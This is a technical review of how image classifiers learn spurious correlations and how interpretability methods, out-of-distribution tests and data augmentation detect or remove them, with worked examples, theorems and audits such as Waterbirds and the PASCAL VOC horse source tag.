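# Detecting and removing spurious correlations in image classifiers: interpretability, out-of-distribution testing and data augmentation compared

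## Spurious correlations and the three remedies

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels agree with those that people gave to a large set of pictures. Those pictures usually contain more than the thing to be recognised. If nearly all the cows stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the cow does, and a network can score well by detecting grass.

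A *spurious correlation* is a link between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data but doesn't follow from what the label means. If a trained model relies on such a feature, the feature is a *shortcut*. The *core feature* is the one that makes the label correct, such as the cow in a photo labelled "cow". Relying on a shortcut can have serious consequences. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), the brief for a machine-learning competition, describes a network that was meant to find collapsed lungs on X-rays but learned to find chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a network misses untreated collapsed lungs, in the patients who most need the diagnosis.

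Developers have three common remedies for spurious correlations: inspecting what the model bases its predictions on (interpretability), testing it on data unlike the training data (out-of-distribution testing), and training it on altered images (data augmentation). These remedies serve different purposes and require different things of the developer.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training pictures. This objective does not specify which feature the network should use, and networks often learn to rely on the one that is simpler to learn. Developers then usually check the model on a test set, a random portion of the same collection that they kept out of training. This check can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it does not reveal a shortcut, because the same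 correlation is present in both the training and test sets.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses a toy task to show how a network can learn a spurious correlation. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, and all three rules pass a test on similar images. This network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers moved the shapes around.

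Sometimes the training data cannot determine which feature a classifier should use. The EffiSciences competition supplied 20,000 labelled images of old and young faces, each with the word "old" or "young" printed over it, and the word always matched the face. A classifier could therefore fit every label by judging the face or by reading the word. The two methods gave different answers only on the competition's test images, where the word matched the face half the time.

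The case also bears on a disagreement over definitions. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), objects to an earlier version of that definition, arguing that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The objection seems right, since the printed word predicts the label without exception in training, yet a classifier meant to judge faces should not rely on it.

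Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the user wants to identify the kind of bird, but relevant if the user wants to identify the habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those created by careless data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, which would also appear in a perfectly representative collection of bird photographs.

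A model that relies on a shortcut can even score higher on an ordinary test. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Invisible Shortcuts* using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. They randomly assigned each class one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. As that share grew large, accuracy dropped on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed by the same rule. A developer with only the second test set would have mistaken the worse model for the better one. The researchers created this correlation artificially, but a weaker one of the same sort exists in the original ImageNet. Their evidence is that a network trained on the untouched images carried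 more information about JPEG settings than one trained after they had removed the correlation between class and compression.

### Waterbirds, and a worked example

The standard controlled example is a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from an existing collection that included an exact outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. The scenes show either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

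A *group* is the set of images that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land, and landbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The validation set, which developers use to choose settings, and the test set instead have half the birds in each class on land and half on water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

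*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of accuracy(g)

Average accuracy can hide a classifier's failure on a small group because it weights each group by its size. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 images, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95% of each class on the matching background. A classifier that uses only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% but misclassify all 50 birds on mismatched backgrounds. A classifier that uses only the bird, and correctly identifies 92% of birds on either background, would have a lower average accuracy of 92%.

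| Group (invented data) | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

On data like these, the model that relies on the background scores three percentage points higher than the model that relies on the bird, so a developer who ranks models by average accuracy picks it. When the backgrounds are rebalanced so that each group has 250 images, the background model's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level, while the bird model's stays at 92%. The background model misclassifies every image in the mismatched groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

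The evidence of failure was in 50 of the ordinary test set's 1,000 images. Finding it required sorting the images by background, and in a group of 25 images, a single mistake changes the score by four percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set for this reason. They could do this only because they made the images themselves. They reweighted their published averages to the training proportions, so the averages estimate what an ordinary test would have shown.

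Real networks fall between the two imaginary ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, in the standard way. After 300 passes through the training data, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A network stopped after one pass had 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on its worst group, almost the same as the imaginary network that relies on the background. The longer-trained network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so checking each group's accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the problem either.

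Waterbirds has limits as a benchmark. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) notes that a group-label method, which needs to know which group each training image belongs to, had already reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on it. Worst-group accuracy also depends on which groups are listed, and *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in them. A high score on the four Waterbirds groups shows that a model does not rely on land and water backgrounds, but it is little evidence about whether the model relies on other cues, such as the photographer's signature.

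### The remedies as procedures

Interpretability methods start with a trained model and a set of images to run through it. The most common tool is the *attribution map*, or saliency map, which shows how much each pixel or region of an image counted towards a prediction. For a Waterbirds model, a person would make maps for some photographs and check whether the bright regions fall on the bird or on the lake. A *concept method* measures how far a prediction depends on an idea that a person has named beforehand, such as stripes or water. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between image and label, from a few active features at a time. The hope is that people can interpret these features and name them afterwards. Other methods list the training images that most influenced a given prediction.

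Interpretability methods produce a picture, a score or a list that a person then has to judge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. For example, a saliency map can mark the corner of an X-ray that contains a hospital tag, but a radiologist has to recognise that the tag has no bearing on arthritis. Because nobody can look at thousands of maps, some methods cluster them and show a person the typical patterns. Maps also work better for shortcuts that sit in one place, such as a tag, than for compression traces, which run through the whole image and leave no particular region to mark.

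An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test* measures a trained model's accuracy on labelled images drawn differently from the training images, for instance from another hospital or with other backgrounds, and compares it with the model's ordinary test accuracy. A person has to choose how the images should differ and get the labels. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good OOD test has a clear shift in the data, a well-defined right answer (white noise has none), and enough difficulty that most current models struggle.

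Waterbirds changes little besides the background, so a drop in score there suggests that the model relied on the background. A new hospital may change the scanner, the patients and the frequency of the disease all at once, and any of these could cause a drop. A good score can also mislead, because a test exposes only the shortcuts it disrupts. In the toy task of stars and moons, varying the size of the shapes at random would expose a network that counts white pixels but not one that relies on position. The network that looks for chest drains would still score well at a second hospital if the X-rays there were also taken after treatment.

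*Data augmentation* is applied earlier, before or during training. It adds altered copies of the training images, or generated images, while keeping the labels, and so produces a different trained model. The person using it must choose a rule that alters the features the classifier should ignore and preserves those it should use. Turning photographs grey, for example, is harmless for telling stars from moons but a poor idea for species that differ mainly in colour. For Waterbirds, the obvious rule is to paste each bird onto random scenery, which requires outlines of the birds or some way of estimating them.

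The benefit of augmentation depends on its *coverage*, the set of shortcuts it actually varies. Random scenery covers the lake and the forest, but not a tendency of waterbird photographs to come from one make of camera. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) also found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Stojnić and colleagues found the reverse for the invisible traces they studied, where measures aimed at JPEG compression also made models less sensitive to other kinds of trace. The two results may not conflict. Compression and camera traces are all faint low-level signals, so an alteration that weakens one is likely to weaken the others. Altering a background is much less likely to weaken the signal from a printed word.

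### Detection and removal, suspected and unknown shortcuts

Detecting a shortcut means finding out that a model relies on a feature it should ignore, and removing it means ending that reliance. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test can detect a shortcut but does not remove it, because testing leaves the model unchanged. Interpretability also leaves the model unchanged, unless someone uses the explanation to alter the data or the training. Augmentation may remove a shortcut, but a developer who has trained on images with random backgrounds still needs a test to learn whether the earlier model used the background and whether the new one does.

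A network can encode information without relying on it, so Stojnić and colleagues measure the two separately. They test whether a network encodes information about compression by training a simple classifier to recover the JPEG setting from the network's internal representation of an image. To test whether that information affects the network's answer, they measure accuracy first when the test image shares its JPEG setting with the reference images of its own class, and then when it shares the setting with those of all the other classes. If accuracy differs between the two conditions, the setting is interfering with recognition.

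Not every use of context needs to be removed. Lynch and colleagues observe that people use context too. They call a spurious feature harmful when it is enough to trigger a label without the object present, and they test for harm by reversing the correlation, so that each class appears on backgrounds that went with other classes in training.

How useful the three remedies are depends heavily on whether anyone suspects the shortcut beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model that is meant to detect knee arthritis but relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. If she has heard about the tag, she can take images that carry it and make maps for the diagnosis associated with it. She can also erase the tag and see whether the prediction changes, or retrain the model with tags pasted on at random. If she hasn't heard about the tag, she may look only at maps of images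 without one, which can't reveal the problem. She can still collect X-rays from elsewhere or apply a broad range of alterations in training, but she has to hope that one of these happens to break the link between the tag and the diagnosis.

Whether a shortcut is visible is separate from whether an engineer suspects it. She can see a tag in an image without suspecting it, and she can suspect compression traces she can't see and test for them by recompressing her images.

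### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs give guarantees for every model and dataset that meets their assumptions, but real networks and photographs may not meet them. In an audit, an expert examines a trained classifier for shortcuts that no experimenter put there. Finding one shows that the method can succeed, but an audit can't give a success rate because nobody knows how many shortcuts the expert missed.

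Experimenters can test a detection method with a *planted shortcut*, a spurious feature they insert themselves, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of one class. They confirm that the model uses the tag by adding it to other images and counting how often the prediction switches to that class. Because they know whether the model uses the shortcut, they can count both misses (the method fails to reveal a shortcut the model uses) and false alarms (it points to one the model does not use). A pasted tag may be easier to find than shortcuts that occur naturally in real data.

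Data from working hospitals show how much a shortcut harms a classifier's performance in practice, but many conditions change at once and their effects are hard to separate. Benchmarks allow comparison by running many models through one fixed test, but they cover only the shifts their builders thought of. The direct evidence on removal comes from training trials, in which researchers train the same network with and without the remedy and measure both on groups where the shortcut fails.

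## Proofs about what each remedy can guarantee

### Training data alone cannot identify a shortcut

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no program can, in general, work out from labelled images alone which features are shortcuts, because two different causal processes can produce identical data.

Their example uses pictures of handwritten digits in red or green, each with one of two labels. The pictures are pooled from two collections of equal size, and two different histories could have produced them. In the first, the digit's shape determines the label, apart from random mistakes in 25% of cases. Colour is the shortcut, matching the label 80% of the time in one collection and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label, with mistakes in 15% of cases. Shape is the unstable feature, matching the label 80% of the time in one collection and 70% in the other. Both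 histories give the same frequencies in the pooled data.

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

A program given only pictures and labels receives the same input under either history, so it returns the same classifier, which must rely on a shortcut in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any pooled dataset containing a spurious correlation, some other history yields the same data but divides the features differently into core and spurious.

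They then built both datasets and tested several training methods on images where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Standard training scored 14.5% when shape was the core feature and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, a method that uses a standard model to infer which images belong together, scored 67.2% with shape as the core feature and 17.8% with colour. Invariant risk minimisation, which favours features whose link with the label is the same in every collection, scored 66.4% and 84.7%, but the researchers had told it which collection each image came from. EIIL had seemed to work without that information because researchers usually test it on the version where shape is the core feature, which suits its assumptions. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* makes a related criticism of methods that train without group labels. Developers still choose the settings for these methods on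 a validation set, and that set carries assumptions that may not hold in real projects.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a shorter argument that applies easily to Waterbirds. When bird and background disagree, as in a photograph of a waterbird in a forest, the correct label is "water" if it refers to the kind of bird and "land" if it refers to the habitat. For each of these photographs, a classifier's answer is right under one reading and wrong under the other, so its accuracies on them under the two readings add up to 100%. When the training data fit both readings equally well, no training method can determine which one the developer meant.

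Distinguishing core features from spurious ones requires information beyond the images and labels. Lin and colleagues show that extra information about each image, such as when or where it was taken, can be enough if it meets two conditions. First, once the core feature is known, this information must not help predict the label any further. Second, for every spurious feature, it must be possible to use the information to split the data into groups in which the feature's link with the label differs. They tested this on celebrity photographs in which smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. With one extra annotation per face, such as whether the person looked young, accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6%, no better than standard training. With seven annotations, it reached 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation using the gender labels.

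In all three remedies, this outside information usually comes from a person's judgement about which features should matter.

### Why training uses a shortcut when the core feature is enough

In the digit example, neither feature is fully reliable, so the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. In most photographs, the core feature is enough to determine the label. A bird's body shows what kind of bird it is, so a network could in principle fit every training label from the body alone. Its reliance on the background therefore needs a different explanation.

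Two groups of researchers have looked for one in linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. An example's *margin* is its score in favour of the correct label, so a negative margin means a mistake. The *max-margin classifier* is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, the standard method for repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce error, approaches this classifier whenever a linear rule can fit all the labels.

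Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, began by reducing the problem to four points representing cows and camels on grass and on sand. Each point has one number for the animal and one for the background. On these points, the max-margin classifier ignores the background completely, however strongly it correlates with the animal.

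They found the missing ingredient in how real examples vary. Fitting a larger set of images by their core features takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger set contains more odd cases. The majority group, such as cows on grass, therefore costs a lot to fit by shape alone, and the small minority group costs little. The cheapest solution uses the background for the majority and the core features for the few exceptions. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by core features, divided by the size needed to fit everyone. For a background feature that takes the values +1 and −1, under conditions that make the task deliberately easy, they prove that

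1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the background ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an image with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If r is 1, the upper limit on the weight is zero, so the classifier ignores the background.

Training always stops after a finite time, which leaves the classifier partly reliant on the background even with the four points. All examples start with similar errors, so the first updates raise the background's weight in proportion to how much more often it agrees with the label than disagrees. Later updates correct this, but they shrink as the errors shrink. The remaining reliance falls only as 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the time. To isolate this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced set of images and copied the majority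 group until it outnumbered the minority ten to one. The copies don't change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the copied set relied more on the shortcut.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes another route to the same failure. In its example task, one feature always equals the label. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times larger in scale, and 298 other features are pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly, then scored under 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it produces a large margin. The model fits the examples where the shortcut fails by memorising their noise, which does not help on new data. The paper proves that the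 max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut fails on under a tenth of the training data, there are enough noise features and the shortcut is large enough. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network looks similar, since it also fitted every training image but did poorly on its worst test group.

The model in this task had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so the failure can occur even when a model has fewer weights than examples. Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the preference for large margins, and propose training losses that push all margins towards the same value. In their linear task, a classifier with equal margins on every training example must rely on the perfect feature alone if there are more examples than features.

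Nobody has to label the shortcut, so this approach seems to get around Lin and colleagues' theorem, but it requires knowing that the core feature always predicts the label and that the shortcut sometimes fails to. In the EffiSciences competition, the printed word always matched the face in training, so a classifier could achieve perfectly equal margins by reading the word.

### What an attribution map cannot settle

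Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, an attribution map that highlights a hospital tag may not help an engineer determine whether the model's output depends on the tag.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if an image's feature attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on that image and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are both complete and linear, and many people had taken these properties as a reason to trust them.

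The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user asks about. It further assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose an engineer reads an attribution and decides whether the model responds to small changes in a feature. *Sensitivity* is her chance of flagging a model that does respond, and *specificity* her chance of clearing one that doesn't, both taken over the least favourable model. The conclusion is that

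specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 50% on each, which meets this limit exactly. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee more.

An invented example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of the tag, from 0 (black) to 1, with the X-ray at 0.8 and a black baseline. The "flat" model outputs 0.9 for every brightness between 0.6 and 1, but 0.1 at black. The "steep" model's output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between brightness 0.6 and 1, passing 0.5 at 0.8, and is also 0.5 at black. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output on the X-ray minus the output at black. This is 0.8 for the flat model, even though small changes in the X-ray's brightness don't affect its output, and 0 for the steep model, whose output changes strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this example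 by showing that changes to a model's outputs far from the image can produce any attribution while its outputs near the image stay the same.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. From the attributions, the engineer could have correctly predicted that blacking out the tag entirely would lower the flat model's output by 0.8 and leave the steep model's unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to that prediction because it concerns ranges that exclude at least part of the baseline. Such predictions are less reliable with thousands of interacting pixels, since a complete method has to divide one total among all of them.

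The theorem concerns worst-case models, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that training ever produces them. But they also show that attributions can fail on less contrived models. For a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. In their trials on small image networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, as did the simpler methods they compared.

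One of those simpler methods is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which provably identifies whether the output responds to small enough changes but can fail for larger ones. The theorem covers conclusions drawn from one image's attributions, so it doesn't directly apply to a person who compares maps across many images. It also doesn't cover concept methods or sparse autoencoders, so it leaves their reliability open.

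*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear attributions to individual features cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that attributions to whole groups of features can. The paper contrasts these simple functions with the complex ones that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. That contrast seems overstated, since their counterexamples need only a few linear pieces. The result about groups still fits the problem of spurious correlations well, because a cue such as a hospital tag is a group of pixels that mean little individually.

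Bilodeau and colleagues' own way out is to change the feature and watch the output. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and the engineer wants to detect a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ, then n random trials never raise a false alarm and have

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a model with L = 1, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in one pixel, each trial has a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that must change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate about 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90%. The engineer must also know which pixels to change, so this guarantee applies only to a shortcut she already suspects.

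### A guarantee from testing covers only the changes tested

With enough randomly drawn images, an OOD test gives a good estimate of the model's error on one kind of shifted image, but it is harder to draw conclusions about other images. Alavi's *audited certificate* is a formula that turns a set of these estimates into an upper limit on error for any type of model.

The tester takes ordinary labelled images and edits them in a way that should leave the label alone, for example by replacing the background. An automatic checker, the *validator*, discards edits that seem to have damaged the object. The tester counts how often the model's answer changes on the edits that remain, and audits a sample of them for *false accepts*, edits that changed the object although the image kept its old label. If an edit really did preserve the object, the model can be wrong on the edited image only if it was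 wrong on the original or changed its answer. With high probability, therefore,

error on edited images ≤ ordinary error + s₁ + (rate of changed answers + s₂) / (1 − d)

The terms s₁ and s₂ allow for sampling error, and d is the highest false-accept rate consistent with the audit. Dividing by 1 − d corrects for changes of answer that false accepts may have hidden. If there are several types of edit, the tester uses the largest value of the last term.

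As an invented example, suppose a model has 5% ordinary error and changes its answer on 8% of edited images. The tester has 2,000 images for each measurement and two types of edit, and an audit of 50 edits of each type finds no false accepts. At 95% confidence, the false-accept rate could still be as high as 9.1%, and the certificate limits the error to about 21%. Without the allowances, the limit would be 13%. Alavi checked the formula in 200 simulated repetitions with a linear model. The limit held every time, but with 200 audited edits of each type it averaged 48.4%, while the true worst error was 32.5%.

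The guarantee covers any mixture of the tested edits but nothing else, so it excludes shortcuts that nobody edited and images with two edits applied at once. In the simulated model, two edits that separately changed the answer in 24% and 19.5% of cases produced 100% error when combined. The certificate also assumes that the validator does not favour images the model handles well. When Alavi simulated a validator that rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the model's answer, the limit failed in 98% of repetitions. The guarantee also no longer holds if a tester uses the same images to choose the edits and then to compute the certificate.

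### An additive rule for partial augmentation

If augmentation randomises every spurious feature and leaves the core feature intact, the resulting classifier can rely only on the core feature. Real augmentation covers only some shortcuts. Alavi's main theorem addresses this case for a linear model with one core feature and several spurious ones. Each feature is binary, the two labels are equally common, and the features are independent given the label. Training uses unlimited data, in which every image is an edited copy with all the covered shortcuts randomised.

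Each feature then has a strength (Alavi's term is *salience*) that depends on the share p of training images in which it matches the label:

strength = ln(p / (1 − p))

Randomising a feature makes it match the label half the time, so its strength becomes ln(1) = 0 and it drops out. For an image whose core feature is intact, the classifier is correct exactly when

core strength + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that match the label − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that don't > 0

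Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the model and draft the proofs, so independent checking matters more than usual. This rule is easy to check, because when features are independent, the best prediction does add up the evidence from each in this way.

In an invented example, the bird has strength 2.5, the background 3 and a photographer's signature 2. Features with these strengths match the label in about 92%, 95% and 88% of training images. The table shows the sum for each group under each choice of augmentation, along with the accuracy on an ordinary test.

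| Shortcuts covered | Both match | Background reversed | Signature reversed | Both reversed | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 98.3% |
| Signature only | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 95.3% |
| Background only | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.4% |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 92.4% |

Without augmentation, the classifier gets a bird on the wrong background right, because the bird and the signature together outweigh the background (2.5 − 3 + 2 = 1.5). Covering only the signature lowers the sum to −0.5, so a developer who fixed the signature problem would make the background problem worse. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reported this effect. The rule gives the exact condition for it, which is that covering a shortcut makes the classifier get a group wrong if the shortcut favored the correct class and its strength was at least as large as the group's sum before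 covering.

The lowest sum in each row still rises with every shortcut covered, from −2.5 to −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the worst group never loses accuracy. Covering only the background makes every group correct, because the bird (2.5) then outweighs the signature (2). In general, a developer can stop once the core outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined, and covering the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest edits. An ordinary test would rank these models in the wrong order, with the two that classify every group correctly at the bottom.

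The first row also shows how a careful OOD test can miss a shortcut. If a tester takes images where both shortcuts match the label, the classifier makes no errors when the shortcuts are reversed one at a time, but misclassifies every image when both are reversed. Alavi describes a similar case and recommends measuring how much the model's score changes, since it changes even when the predicted label doesn't.

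In simulations with 100,000 training examples, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifier in 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, and all of these disagreements were close to ties. The rule depends heavily on editing every image. When Alavi edited only half of them, the classifier still gave some weight to the covered shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses in other groups occurred.

### When an edit changes the object

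An augmentation program that replaces a waterbird with a landbird by mistake, and keeps the label "waterbird", teaches the classifier that the bird is unreliable. If such false accepts are a fraction of the edited images, they weaken the core feature, and Alavi derives how large the fraction can be before some group fails:

limit = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is the share of training images in which the core matches the label before any false accepts, and q = 1/(1 + e^−R), where R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts. In the invented example, covering only the background gives a limit of about 5%. Covering the signature too raises the limit to 50%, because no shortcut is left to outweigh a weakened core. Unequal classes lower the limit. If one class makes up a fifth of the data, the limit is about 20%, even with full coverage and an almost perfectly reliable core.

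A false accept does far more harm when the data are noiseless. Suppose the signature is uncovered and matches the label in every genuine training image. A false accept then shows a landbird with a waterbird signature and the label "waterbird". A classifier that fits this example must rely on the signature over the bird. A genuine landbird with a waterbird signature, which belongs to the worst group, looks the same apart from the randomised background, but its correct label is "landbird". Any classifier that ignores the background and fits the false accept must therefore misclassify the genuine image. Alavi proves that the max-margin classifier can give the core feature no weight, provided that the training set also includes a genuine edit with the opposite pattern of covered features.

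A simulation with 1,000 training points and three shortcuts, one of them covered, reproduced this. With no false accepts, the classifier got every group right. With one false accept, worst-group accuracy fell to 0% after 873 steps of gradient descent, as soon as the classifier had fitted the falsely accepted point. The drop is this large partly because all images in a group are identical in this set-up once their core is intact, so a group's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

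A strong enough penalty on large weights stopped the classifier from fitting the bad point, and kept every group correct with up to five false accepts among the 1,000 points. A stronger penalty still worked with 30. A single genuine training image in which the uncovered shortcut disagreed with the label would also make the classifier give the core feature some weight again. Standard Waterbirds has such images, since one bird in twenty stands on the wrong background, so the most alarming version of the result applies to stronger correlations.

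### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

The linear proofs assume that the classifier receives the core feature as a number. A deep network has to build its features from pixels and may never build a usable version of the core feature, in which case covering the shortcuts leaves it with little else to classify by. The features it does build may mix bird and background. Shortcuts in photographs are rarely independent, since a lake tends to come with reflections, a certain light and perhaps a certain photographer. Networks also don't train to the infinite limits that several of the proofs describe.

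Nagarajan and colleagues expect real networks to fail in ways that their two mechanisms do not cover. Lin and colleagues give no guarantee for general nonlinear feature extractors, although their impossibility result does not depend on the type of model. In Alavi's experiments with image networks, the additive rule mostly predicted correctly which groups would gain or lose, but accuracy declined gradually as false accepts increased, without the sharp limit that the formula predicts.

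The attribution theorem, by contrast, applies better to complex models. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that models are flexible enough to behave one way near an image and another way far from it, which is truer of deep networks than of simple models. The theorem fails for purely linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly. The audited certificate makes no assumption about the network. Its weak point is the validator, which is often also a neural network and may rely on the same background as the model under test.

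## Shortcuts that explanations exposed in trained models

The impossibility theorem for attribution maps concerns the worst case, but audits of existing classifiers show that the maps sometimes do expose shortcuts in practice. The best-known case involves a photograph collection that researchers had used for almost a decade without noticing the shortcut.

### The source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models had nearly equal average precision on horses, a score that rewards ranking true horse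 pictures above the rest, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

The researchers then made attribution maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP starts from the model's score for a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit of the model divides the relevance it holds among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

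relevance of unit i = sum, over the units j that i feeds, of (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j

LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the class score that LRP started from.

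The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a source tag, a line of copyright text in the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags, in the test set as well as the training set.

Image edits confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When the tag was erased from a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. The model therefore needed the tag to recognise the horse in that photograph, and the tag could produce the label with no horse present. These edits to example images show what the tag does, but not how often it determines the label.

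The tag can't explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. Many of those came from riding competitions, and in them the maps highlighted the hurdles. The same model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Researchers often call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

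### Grouping thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* to avoid reading every map by eye. The method computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and sorts them into groups that a person can inspect. It sorts them with spectral clustering, which links maps by similarity and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The clustering also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump from one to the next suggests how many well-separated groups there are.

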